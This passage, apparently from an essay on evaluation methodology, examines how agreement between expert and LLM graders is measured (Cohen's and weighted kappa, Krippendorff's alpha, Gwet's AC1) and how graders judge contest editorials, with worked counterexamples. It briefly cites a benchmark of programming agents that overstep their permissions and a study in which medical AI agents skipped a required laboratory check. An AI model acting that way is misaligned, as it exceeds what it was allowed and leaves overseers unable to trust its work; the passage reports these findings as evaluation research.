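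Two hundred proofs were too few to rank the best graders. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B had the highest raw agreement on that sample, at 0.875 (95% interval 0.830 to 0.920), but on the full set of 1,000 proofs DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher, with 0.873 against 0.842 for GPT-OSS-120B.

### When one answer is rare

Raw agreement was even higher on some other questions on the editorial form, but kappa was about zero. The counts in this table can also be derived from the published figures. To "flag" an editorial means to report the problem named in the first column.

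| Problem | Neither flags | Only expert flags | Only Gemini flags | Both flag | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 12 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.818 | 0.611 |
| Misleading addition | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.000 |
| Wrong crucial detail | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.909 | −0.048 |
| Missing crucial detail | 21 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.955 | 0.000 |

For a wrong crucial detail, the expert flagged only DeepSeek-R1's editorial on the problem Chained Maimai Slides, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged only a different one. Chance agreement is (21 × 21 + 1 × 1)/484 = 442/484, slightly more than the observed 440/484, so kappa is just below zero. For a missing crucial detail, the expert again flagged only the Chained Maimai Slides editorial, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged nothing. Observed and chance agreement are both exactly 21/22, so kappa is 0.

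When almost every answer is the same, pₑ is close to 1, so the denominator of kappa is very small. A single disagreement can then lower kappa from perfect agreement to chance level. If Gemini 3 Pro had flagged the right editorial for its missing detail, kappa on that question would have been 1 instead of 0.

Kappa can also fall without either grader getting worse. Suppose two graders are each right 90% of the time, on sound and unsound editorials alike, and err independently. Raw agreement is then 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 whatever the mix of editorials. Gwet's equations give these values of kappa:

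| Share of editorials that are incorrect | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 32% | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 0.82 | 0.07 |

Two kappas are therefore hard to compare unless their items had a similar mix of answers, and kappa will tend to drop as models make fewer mistakes. The 32% row happens to match the study's own result on correctness. An expert who was never wrong and a model that was right 82% of the time would produce the same row, so we can't tell from these figures whether both graders are good or one is excellent and the other mediocre.

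In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for programming agents that overstep their permissions, Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for violations in reading files and 0.37 for instruction following, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two kinds of violation that rarely occurred. The paper also reports the average of the four, 0.30, which doesn't show how widely they vary.

It attributes the near-zero values to the "prevalence paradox", in which raw agreement is high but kappa is low. Hadhoud and colleagues likewise attribute their low values to imbalance and a small sample, and did not rely on those questions in their main analysis. That was sensible, but rarity only explains why kappa is unstable and does not show that the grader is good. Gemini 3 Pro found none of the expert's cases on three of the four questions in the table, so a kappa near zero fairly describes its performance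 on those three.

The most useful remedy is to calculate agreement on the rare answer alone. If both graders flag *a* items, and *b* and *c* are the numbers that only one of them flags, this is

2a / (2a + b + c)

In their 1990 analysis of the paradox, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting this figure together with the same figure for the common answer. For correctness, agreement on "incorrect" is 12/16, or 75%, and agreement on "correct" is 24/28, or 86%. For a missing crucial detail, the figures are 0% and 98%. The 0% rests on a single editorial, so the plain count, none found out of one, is less misleading than the percentage. A more reliable estimate would require more editorials with this fault, which may mean searching for them deliberately.

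Kappa can be well below raw agreement even when no answer dominates. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls this gap "kappa deflation" and measures it for a range of model graders. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59 to illustrate the effect of one category dominating. But those figures imply chance agreement (pₑ) of about 0.51, which is what two answers used almost equally often would produce. If the graders had only two options, the gap is just kappa's ordinary correction for chance agreement.

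### Scores with an order

Ordinary kappa treats scores of 6 and 7 as a complete disagreement, the same as scores of 0 and 7. The expert and Gemini 3 Pro also rated how hard each contest problem was to understand, from 0 to 5. They gave the same rating for only 7 of the 22 editorials, and kappa was −0.006. Neither number measures how far apart the other 15 pairs of ratings were.

Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, extended the statistic to give partial credit for near misses. The usual version for marks is quadratic weighted kappa, which uses squared differences. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two graders' scores for item i, then

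κ_w = 1 − [(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²] / [(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ − yⱼ)²]

The numerator is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores for the same item. The denominator is the average squared difference over every pairing of a score from one grader with a score from the other, which is the value expected if the scores were matched at random.

Two simpler measures are common. Mean absolute error is the average difference in points, ignoring its direction, and agreement within one point is the share of items on which the scores differ by at most one. The three measures can disagree about which grader is better. In this invented example, an expert and two other graders score ten proofs from 0 to 7:

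| Proof | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Grader A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Grader B | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Agreement within one point | 60% | 90% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.69 |

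Grader B does better on the two simple measures, having matched the expert on nine proofs out of ten. But B gave full marks to proof 1, which was worthless. That seven-point miss adds 49 to B's total squared error, while A's four two-point misses add up to 16. B's record is better for estimating a typical score, but anyone who uses the scores to decide which proofs to accept should probably prefer A, or at least find out why B misgraded proof 1.

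Weighting kappa doesn't solve the problem of rare answers. Suppose an expert gives 6 to five strong proofs and 7 to five others, and a second grader also uses only 6 and 7 but matches the expert on half of them. The two are always within one point and the mean absolute error is 0.5, yet quadratic weighted kappa is 0. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports this problem in real ratings. Where nearly all the ratings were the same, weighted kappa varied widely and could be negative. On a count that varied more from item to item, it was 0.85 with quadratic weights and 0.91 with linear ones.

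In health research, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies* uses "agreement" for how close the scores are to being identical and "reliability", in a narrower sense than usual, for how well the scores distinguish the items. Mean absolute error measures agreement. Weighted kappa depends on both, so it will be low for ten nearly identical proofs even if the graders are never more than a point apart.

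Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho ignore the level of the scores and compare only their order. A grader who always gives two points too many can still have a perfect rank correlation. Grayzel's results show how much the choice can matter:

| Model grader | Raw agreement, pass or fail | Kappa, pass or fail | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.716 | 0.623 |
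| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.664 | 0.660 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | 0.840 | 0.645 | 0.704 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | 0.568 | 0.676 |

Of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B was the best at deciding which proofs passed but the worst at ranking them as the experts did. The models could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, while the experts also used the marks in between, so no model could match the experts' ranking completely.

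### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa compares two graders who have both marked everything. Larger projects such as QEDBENCH rarely work like that, because many experts share the grading. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, describes a statistic that copes with any number of graders and with missing grades:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between grades of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected if all the grades were pooled and paired at random. Disagreement can be measured by whether the two grades differ, by their difference in rank or by their squared difference in points. In Krippendorff's example, four graders assess twelve items, and 7 of the 48 possible grades are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the grades are treated as categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers. A reported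 alpha therefore means little unless readers know which measure of disagreement was used.

With two graders and complete data, alpha adds almost nothing. The correctness labels for the 22 editorials make a pool of 44, of which 28 are "correct" and 16 "incorrect", with four disagreements:

α = 1 − (43 × 4)/(28 × 16) = 0.616

Krippendorff's alpha is nearly the same as the kappa of 0.611. It also has the same problem with rare answers, and is −0.024 for wrong crucial details and 0 for missing ones. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposes alpha as the standard measure for all coded data, so that researchers don't have to choose among many coefficients. The case for alpha is strongest when the set of graders changes from item to item.

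In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) used 631 student answers, each graded by two to five humans. They replaced one human grader with a model and recalculated alpha. With the best combination of model and prompt, alpha stayed level or rose on 91 of 103 criteria. However, they had tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, and the best of so many will look better than it is unless it is chosen and tested on different answers.

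A panel's alpha can also depend on a few items or a single grader. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three language models each graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The models' alpha was about twice the examiners'. Without three contested answers, which concerned a point the regulations don't cover, alpha was 0.79 for the models and 0.73 for the examiners. Leaving out one examiner also closed the gap, because the other two had an alpha of 0.76 on all 15 answers.

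### Gwet's AC1

Gwet designed another coefficient, AC1, specifically for cases where one answer is rare. It has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two possible answers,

pₑ = 2q(1 − q)

where q is the share of grades, averaged over the two graders, that fall on one of the answers. This pₑ is largest when the two answers are equally common and shrinks towards zero when one of them dominates, the opposite of what happens in kappa.

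Gwet reasons that graders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that graders who give nearly every item the same answer are probably not guessing much. In a simulation where 95% of the items had the same true answer and each grader guessed on 5% of all items, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32% to 39% on average, and AC1 underestimated it by less than 1%.

The simulated graders, however, were always right when they weren't guessing. A model grader that overlooks a whole class of errors isn't guessing either, but AC1 treats its failure to report them as informed judgment. On the 22 editorials, AC1 is 0.66 for correctness, the only one of the four questions on which Gemini 3 Pro found any of the cases the expert identified. AC1 is higher on the three questions where it found none: 0.78 for misleading additions, 0.90 for wrong details and 0.95 for missing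 details. A grader who failed all of Grayzel's 200 proofs without reading them would get an AC1 of about 0.62.

Gwet's example of the paradox is open to the same objection. Two raters classify 125 people, agreeing on 118 positives and disagreeing about the other seven. Raw agreement is 94.4%, kappa is −0.02 and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers the low kappa hard to justify, but the raters never agreed on a negative, so they failed if the purpose was to find negatives.

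AC1 is preferable when separate evidence shows that the graders can recognise the rare answer and the remaining worry is occasional slips. It is a poor choice for testing whether a grader finds rare errors. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against interpreting AC1 values on the Landis and Koch scale, and mentions a weighted version, AC2, for ordered scores.

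*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of bias in model graders, omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided. It relies on raw agreement (pₒ), AC1 and PABAK, a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half when there are two answers. PABAK then equals 2pₒ − 1, so it adds no information to raw agreement. All three figures can be high for a grader that misses every rare case, so the study would be more convincing if it also reported agreement on the rare answer.

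### What a report of agreement should contain

Medical researchers have had a checklist for such reports since 2011, the 15-item Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* explains that most of the items concern methods and interpretation, including who the graders were and how the researchers chose them and the cases. The choice of cases matters a great deal for written solutions. The 22 editorials came from two strong models, but most of those that Gemini 3 Pro later graded came from weaker ones. The larger set surely had a different mix of answers, so the kappa of 0.611 does not apply to it directly, even if Gemini 3 Pro graded just as well.

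For every rubric question, the report should print the full table of one grader's answers against the other's, so that readers can calculate whichever coefficient they prefer and see which grader was stricter. Reconstructing the tables for the 22 editorials was possible only because the numbers were so small. For questions that apply to only some items, such as the severity of an error, the report should also give the number of items.

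A study should report both raw agreement and kappa, with the score of a grader who always gives the most common answer as a baseline. Where errors are rare, it should also report agreement on the rare answer. For grades given in points, it should report the mean absolute error and weighted kappa, and state which weights it used. The average signed difference is also worth reporting, since none of the other measures shows whether a grader is too generous.

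Each agreement figure needs a confidence interval, preferably computed by resampling whole problems. If the grader is a model, the report should also give the number of runs and how much the results varied between them. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on the same 200 proofs, and its raw agreement ranged from about 0.83 to 0.88. The headline figure of 0.875 came from the best run, and the average was 0.851.

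Agreement should be measured on grades that people gave independently, before any discussion, because graders who have settled their differences will agree almost perfectly. The checklist in *Inter‐Rater Reliability in Pre‐Anaesthetic Airway Assessment* covers both this independence and the handling of missing or undecided grades. For example, dropping the "Not Sure" answers from a rubric like IMProofBench's could raise agreement by removing the hardest cases.

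Researchers should also choose their measures before they see the grades, since the same data can give a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.95. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* recommends choosing the graders and the statistical analysis before a study begins, while there is still time to collect enough data.

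## Judging whether the analysis captures the constraints and edge cases

A correct method for a slightly different problem earns no points in a contest, so the grader first checks that the editorial describes the right problem. The safest way is to read the problem statement alone and list its constraints before opening the editorial. Some constraints are explicit, such as the limit of 200,000 pairs of seats in the problem "Arts and Computing Students". Others are implied. For example, an arts student may sit alone in that problem because no rule forbids it. The list should also include edge cases that follow from the rules, such as a row with no empty seats, where nobody can move.

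The grader then marks each constraint as kept, changed or omitted, and adds any condition that the editorial has invented. These examples are for Arts and Computing Students:

| Mark | What the editorial might contain | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | A student may shift into a neighbouring empty seat | None |
| Changed | A student may move to any empty seat | Some impossible cases appear possible |
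| Omitted | No mention of the limit on the number of seats | Answers stay the same, but a slow method may look acceptable |
| Invented | Every arts student needs a computing student too | Some valid seatings appear invalid |

The grader checks whether each departure changes which answers are valid or, for limits on size and time, which methods are fast enough.

Listing the constraints can also reveal errors in the problem statement. In Hungry Piplups, the input section gives the range of Aᵢ as 0 to N − 1, but the list of limits gives it as 1 to 500. GPT-5's editorial relied on the limit of 500 and added a note on what to change if a value could be 0. A grader who hadn't noticed the contradiction might have dismissed that note as padding.

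### Why the list comes first

When an editorial leaves out a constraint, the omission gives the grader no sentence to object to. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in model graders that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation, using 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. Eight designs of model grader told the damaged note from the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (guessing would give 50%).

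Rewording the prompt and taking votes did not fix the problem of missed omissions. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version of this method detected 24.6% of them and raised false alarms on 2.7% of intact notes. Another detected 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found the same weakness when models reviewed answer keys. The models detected wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones. After the researchers subtracted false alarms on undamaged keys, the rates were 30% for wrongly included items and 9% for missing ones, a ratio closer to three.

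Human experts may need the list less. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But the list still helps experts by committing them to a reading of the problem before a fluent editorial can suggest a different one.

A model could probably draft the explicit constraints on the list. Fox and colleagues had models extract facts from consultations written for the purpose, and the models recovered 646 of the 650 facts the writers had listed. An expert should add the implied constraints, which are harder to identify because they have to be inferred.

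### Three cases from the 22 editorials

In the contest problem Chained Maimai Slides, a chain is a continuous sequence of slides that ends at the button where it started. DeepSeek-R1's editorial added that the chosen slides must form an "Eulerian subgraph", in which each button has as many slides leading in as leading out. The problem statement doesn't include this condition, and Hadhoud and colleagues explain that the condition rules out valid solutions made of several separate cycles.

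That explanation needs a small correction, because two separate loops can satisfy the condition on in-degree and out-degree. Suppose one loop runs from button 1 to button 2 and back, and another does the same between buttons 3 and 4. Every button then has one slide in and one slide out. The loops fail only if all the slides must also form a single connected circuit, which the word "Eulerian" often implies. A grader can avoid this kind of imprecision by writing down one valid answer that the invented condition would exclude.

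This editorial is the only one the expert flagged for crucial details, once for a wrong detail and once for a missing one. It is also the only one whose misleading content the expert rated as major. The expert's only comment was "Hallucinated", so readers can't tell which detail was missing or whether one mistake accounts for all three marks.

On Arts and Computing Students, DeepSeek-R1 confused shifting with moving freely. By the procedure above, this is a changed constraint that affects which answers are valid. Yet the expert answered "no" to both questions about crucial details and recorded only a minor misleading detail. The expert instead counted the error under the algorithm, which they called completely wrong.

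The form defines a misleading detail as one that does not affect correctness, but this misreading ruined the solution. The decision can be defended on the grounds that the expert noted that the understanding "becomes wrong" in the section on key insights, so the editorial may have described the rule correctly at first and got it wrong later. On Fickett's Conjecture for Polyominoes, the expert gave the same "minor" mark to a loosely worded description of the quantity to maximise. The algorithm in that editorial was sound but too slow, so the loose wording had done no harm. The mark therefore covers both harmless loose wording and a misreading that ruins the solution.

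A grader can distinguish a misreading from a bad algorithm by checking whether the method would solve the problem under the editorial's reading of it. DeepSeek-R1's construction seats all the mixed pairs first and the remaining arts students after them. This would work if students could move freely, so the error comes from the misreading. GPT-5 also failed on this problem, but its editorial removed the empty seats and paired students in their existing order. That method follows the rule about shifting but chooses the pairs incorrectly, so the fault is in the algorithm.

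The choice of label affects one of the study's conclusions. Hadhoud and colleagues report that most failures came from wrong plans and that severe misunderstandings were rare. By the expert's labels, one of the seven incorrect editorials misunderstood the problem. Adding Arts and Computing Students makes it two of seven, which doubles the estimated rate of misunderstanding, though wrong plans remain the more common cause.

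Easygoing Workplace, a problem about a hierarchy of workers, raises the opposite difficulty. Its input section guarantees that every worker's superior has a smaller number. Both models' editorials omitted this guarantee. The expert noted both omissions but answered "no" to the question about missing crucial details. The reference solution uses the numbering to build its answer directly, while the models' methods traverse the hierarchy and, as the expert observed, do not rely on the guarantee. The expert judged both algorithms correct.

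### What "crucial" means

The expert seems to have judged whether the omission harmed the editorial's method. The wording on the expert's form points to a different test, whether the missing constraint "affects the meaning of the problem". Hadhoud and colleagues then changed this wording to "affects correctness" in the prompt for Gemini 3 Pro. In Easygoing Workplace, a strict reader could answer "yes" to the first version and "no" to the second. Some disagreements between an expert and a model grader could therefore come from the difference in wording and not from the graders.

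Much of the ambiguity disappears if the grader separates conditions on the input from requirements on the answer:

| | Condition on the input | Requirement on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The method has to handle more cases than necessary, which is safe if it is fast enough | The method may produce invalid answers |
| Invented | The method may fail on permitted inputs | The method may reject valid answers |

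Leaving out the numbering guarantee in Easygoing Workplace belongs in the top left cell, because a method that works for any numbering also works for the guaranteed one. Some omissions of this kind are unsafe, though. In Hungry Piplups, the limit of 500 on the values Aᵢ makes a fast solution possible, and GPT-5's editorial called it "the key". DeepSeek-R1's slow method did not use it. The expert again recorded no missing crucial detail and listed the fault under the algorithm.

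If "crucial" means crucial to the method, the question about understanding mostly repeats the later question of whether the algorithm is correct. An editorial with a sound method could never be missing a crucial detail, and one with an unsound method might get either label. A more informative definition depends on the problem instead. A detail is crucial if removing or changing it alters the valid answers for some permitted input, or leaves no method that is fast enough. The grader can record separately whether the editorial's own method depends on the detail. Under this definition, the misread shift is crucial, the numbering in Easygoing Workplace is not, and the limit in Hungry Piplups probably is.

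A written definition is likely to improve consistency. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of medical details without a rubric, the models agreed with a kappa of 0.177. With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.662. The items also differed, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase.

The coding model in Hadhoud and colleagues' experiment received the original statement together with the editorial, so it could in principle recover a constraint that the editorial left out. But the prompt also told it to follow the editorial exactly, which makes an invented or altered constraint harder for it to disregard. This is a reason to treat omissions and inventions differently when predicting whether the program will pass, even if both show that the model that wrote the editorial misread the problem.

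### Testing graders with planted errors

A single editorial with a wrong or missing crucial detail provides almost no evidence of whether a grader can catch such errors. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 errors. If one editorial in 22 has such an error, finding that many would require grading about 2,100 editorials.

Researchers can test a grader with less work by planting errors. They introduce one known error into each of a set of sound solutions, mix these with unedited copies and count how many errors the grader finds. The unedited copies are essential because a grader that objects to everything will find every planted error. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) applies this method carefully, using five versions of each of 720 maths solutions, one of them unedited. Another version changes a number in the middle of the reasoning but keeps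 the correct final answer, so a grader that looks only at the answer will miss the error.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used the same method on people, with 42 reasoning traces that each contained one error. Participants had to locate the error before choosing its type from five options, including "incorrect premise", the option closest to a misread constraint. Asking for the location prevents a grader from getting credit for a vague suspicion.

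In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 proofs that were each designed to lose particular points under the marking scheme. Two human annotators agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76. No model grader reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. The annotators were members of the research team, which may have helped them agree. These figures measure agreement on the total score, and a grader can give the right score while objecting to the wrong line.

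Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, shows that an error may barely change a rubric score. He planted seven errors, one at a time, in a project that seven model graders then marked against a 26-item rubric. The unedited project averaged 95%. Inventing the data lowered the average to 14%, because the rubric gives zero to any project that does so. Removing an adjustment from the statistical model, but leaving the claim in the project's paper that it was used, lowered the average only to 90%. Scores typically differed by nearly four points when the same work was marked twice, so a five-point drop is hard to distinguish from noise. The graders may still have mentioned the missing adjustment in their comments. A test should therefore count how often graders name the planted error, and report the change in score separately.

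Checking the end result can also miss skipped steps. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the errors planted in the work of medical AI agents, but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A majority vote of model graders caught 87% of all the errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%.

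None of these tests inserts a misread constraint into an editorial, which is harder than changing a number because facts tend to appear in several places. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most failed because the fact remained elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. In an editorial, the algorithm itself may depend on the constraint, so deleting the sentence that states it would leave a method that still obeys the constraint.

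Altering the problem statement would be simpler. Researchers could tell a model that students may move to any empty seat, collect its editorial, and ask graders to judge the text against the original statement. The whole editorial would then reflect the same misreading, as it does when a model makes the mistake unprompted. The researchers should first solve both versions on many small inputs and confirm that some answers differ. Otherwise they might penalise a grader for ignoring a change that does not affect the answers.

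### Test inputs as a more objective check

*Coding Triangle* describes a check that doesn't rely on a grader's opinion. The model receives a contest problem and writes a program that generates 50 test inputs, including edge cases and inputs near the size limits. The researchers use the official solution to get the correct outputs, then run the tests on human contestants' submissions that the official tests had already rejected. The model succeeds on a problem only if its tests catch every wrong submission, and its score is the share of the 200 problems on which it succeeds.

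Tests are more reliable when their expected outputs come from the official solution. Zhang and colleagues found that when models wrote both the inputs and the outputs, most tests were wrong. Models' programs also passed these tests up to 40% more often than the official tests, partly because a model that misreads a problem can build the same mistake into its tests. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary programming tasks, test suites written by models accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs because the models had invented requirements that were not in the specification.

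The score measures the ability to think of inputs that break other people's programs, which overlaps with understanding the constraints but isn't the same skill. A model may understand every constraint and still write a poor generator, or its random generator can hit an edge case it never considered. In *Coding Triangle*, scores for editorials and code fell as problems got harder, while scores for test inputs dipped on medium problems and recovered on the hardest, which suggests that the skills are different. Zhang and colleagues attribute this pattern to the many edge cases in medium problems, whereas the hardest ones depend more on choosing the right algorithm. Giving the models the official editorial barely improved their tests, but giving them a correct program helped considerably.

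Technical obstacles also affect the score. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) reports that models often struggled to produce very large inputs or inputs with a tightly constrained structure, and that some wrote a solution to the problem when asked for tests. Neither failure necessarily means that the models misunderstood the constraints.

The check uses only submissions that the official tests rejected, so finding an edge case that those tests missed earns no credit. It also runs no correct programs, so a model that ignored the size limits could do well by generating inputs so large that nearly any program fails on them. The prompt forbids such inputs, but a separate program should verify that each input is legal.

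A test closer to the rubric would be to ask the model, for each constraint on the grader's list, for a legal input on which ignoring that constraint changes the answer. The second sample of Arts and Computing Students is such an input for the rule about shifting. A program could check the model's examples by solving the problem with and without the constraint. This would show whether the model understands what each constraint does, but the grader would still have to read the editorial to check whether its method respects the constraints.

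## Judging whether the described algorithm is correct

An editorial that describes the right problem may still solve it with a method that gives wrong answers or runs too slowly. The grader has to judge this from the text, without a program to run. Five steps cover most of the work:

1. Restate the algorithm in two sentences, one for what it computes and one for how that leads to the answer.
2. Compare it with the reference solution and find the first point where they differ.
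3. Work through small inputs by hand, choosing ones where the difference could matter.
4. Find the claim on which the method depends and check whether the editorial proves it.
5. Work out the number of steps at the largest permitted input.

The grader first restates the algorithm in two sentences, because gaps are easier to see in a short summary. If the grader can't write one, the editorial probably leaves out something essential. Differences from the reference show where to look for errors, though the algorithm may still be correct.

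### A greedy method that fails

GPT-5's editorial for "Arts and Computing Students" keeps the students in order, so the grader can go straight to the method. In the expert's summary, the algorithm ignores the empty seats, goes along the row from the left and pairs neighbours of different kinds. It then pairs up the leftover arts students, and answers NO if a computing student is left over or the students need more than N pairs of seats.

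This plan is greedy, meaning it makes each choice immediately and never revisits it. The reference recurrence compares both options for every student. The two methods could give different results if an early pair leaves a student stranded, so the grader should look for a short row where that happens.

One such row is AACA, with N = 2. All four seats are full, so nobody can move, but the seating is already valid because the C shares a pair with the last A. Starting from f(0) = 0, the recurrence gives:

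| i | Student | Paired with the previous student | Alone | f(i) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | f(0) + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | f(0) + 1 = 1 | f(1) + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| 3 | C | f(1) + 1 = 2 | Not allowed | 2 |
| 4 | A | f(2) + 1 = 2 | f(3) + 1 = 3 | 2 |

Since f(4) = 2 is no more than N, the answer is YES. Under GPT-5's plan, the first two students are alike, so the second A is paired with the C first. That leaves one A on each side of the pair. These two can't sit together with a pair between them, so the row needs three pairs of seats and the plan's answer is NO.

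The summary could also mean that the program pairs the two separated A's anyway. It would then answer YES but print AAAC or ACAA, neither of which the students can reach.

This counterexample is based on the expert's summary, so GPT-5's full text may contain a detail that avoids it. The expert's other comments make that unlikely. The expert notes that an arbitrary choice between AC and CA can make the arrangement longer, and gives "A. AC AA CC AA" as a case to reconsider. As a starting row with N = 5, this has a valid seating that uses all five pairs (AA CA AC CA A.), but pairing unlike neighbours from the left takes six.

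The plan gives acceptable output on all three samples in the problem statement. If separated A's sit alone, it is also right on 89 of the 90 possible rows with N = 1 or 2, failing only on AACA. A grader who tried a few rows at random would probably mark it correct. It is much safer to compare the plan with the recurrence on every small row, using a short program if necessary.

The plan depends on the claim that pairing unlike neighbours early never wastes a seat. The usual proof is an exchange argument, which shows how to change any best solution to include the greedy choice without making it worse. That is impossible for AACA, because its only two-pair seating is AA CA, and putting the second A with the C adds a third pair.

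The plan's only fault is that it gives wrong answers. It runs fast enough, since it needs only a few passes over at most 400,000 seats.

### A condition with half missing

In the contest problem Dependency Flood, some university courses depend on others, and students must be able to finish every course within K semesters. They can take any number of courses at once, so only the length of dependency chains matters. The program receives proposed dependencies one by one and must reject any that would make a chain too long.

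For each course, the reference solution stores f, the number of dependencies in the longest chain ending there, and b, the number in the longest chain starting there. A new dependency from course u to course v creates a chain of length f(u) + 1 + b(v). The program accepts the dependency if this length is less than K.

According to the expert, GPT-5's editorial keeps only the first number. The first sample in the problem statement exposes the error. It has K = 2 and one existing dependency, from course 1 to course 2.

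| Proposed dependency | f(u) | b(v) | f(u) + 1 + b(v) | Correct answer | Answer without b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Reject | Reject |
| 3 → 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Accept | Accept |
| 1 → 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Reject | Accept |

A different method could work with one number per course. The program could add each dependency provisionally, update f along every affected chain, and undo the changes if a chain became too long. The answers would be right, but each rejected proposal might affect most of the 200,000 courses, and there can be 200,000 proposals. The editorial would still be incorrect, but the cause on the form would change from "wrong algorithm" to "suboptimal but correct". The grader therefore needs to determine which check the text describes before choosing a cause.

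DeepSeek-R1's editorial for the same problem shows the opposite risk, that a correct method can look wrong. It rejects a dependency when the two chain lengths add up to at least K + 1, while the reference rejects it when f(u) + 1 + b(v) is at least K. These conditions are equivalent because DeepSeek-R1 counts the courses in a chain and the reference counts the dependencies between them. A grader who compared only the formulas might report an off-by-one error.

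The reference has gaps too. Its running-time bound omits the work on dependencies added during the queries, which DeepSeek-R1's bound includes. It also leaves the proof of its acceptance condition as an exercise.

### The right idea, but too slow

Fickett's Conjecture for Polyominoes concerns a shape made of unit squares and a rotated, shifted copy that overlaps it. The program has to try every placement of the copy and count border cells. DeepSeek-R1's editorial does this correctly but scans the whole grid for each placement, which takes about R × C steps on a grid of R rows and C columns. The reference lists the border cells once and then checks only those, which takes about R + C steps because the shape is convex.

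This matters more on larger grids. A solid 100 by 100 square has 10,000 cells and 396 border cells, so the full scan does about 25 times as much work. At 1,000 by 1,000 the ratio is about 250. The expert expected the slow method to exceed the time limit and chose "suboptimal but correct" as the cause.

The limits in Hungry Piplups allow an actual count. DeepSeek-R1's plan rereads up to a million records for each of 5,000 queries, which takes

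5,000 × 1,000,000 = 5 billion steps.

GPT-5's editorial instead makes two searches for each of the 500 possible starting values, and each search takes about 20 steps because 2²⁰ is roughly a million:

5,000 × 500 × 2 × 20 = 100 million steps.

Contest programmers often assume that a compiled program can do about 100 million simple steps a second. By that estimate, the first method is far over any ordinary time limit, while the second could plausibly meet one. Step counts ignore how long each step takes, so a grader can use them to judge large differences but not a factor of two or three. An editorial calling its method "efficient" doesn't show that the method is fast enough.

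### Unproved claims in proofs

A proof has no running time, but the other steps still apply. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3 had to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. It tried functions of the form ax + b, found 5x and called this the unique solution. The answer is right, but o3 skipped the main difficulty, which is ruling out functions of any other form.

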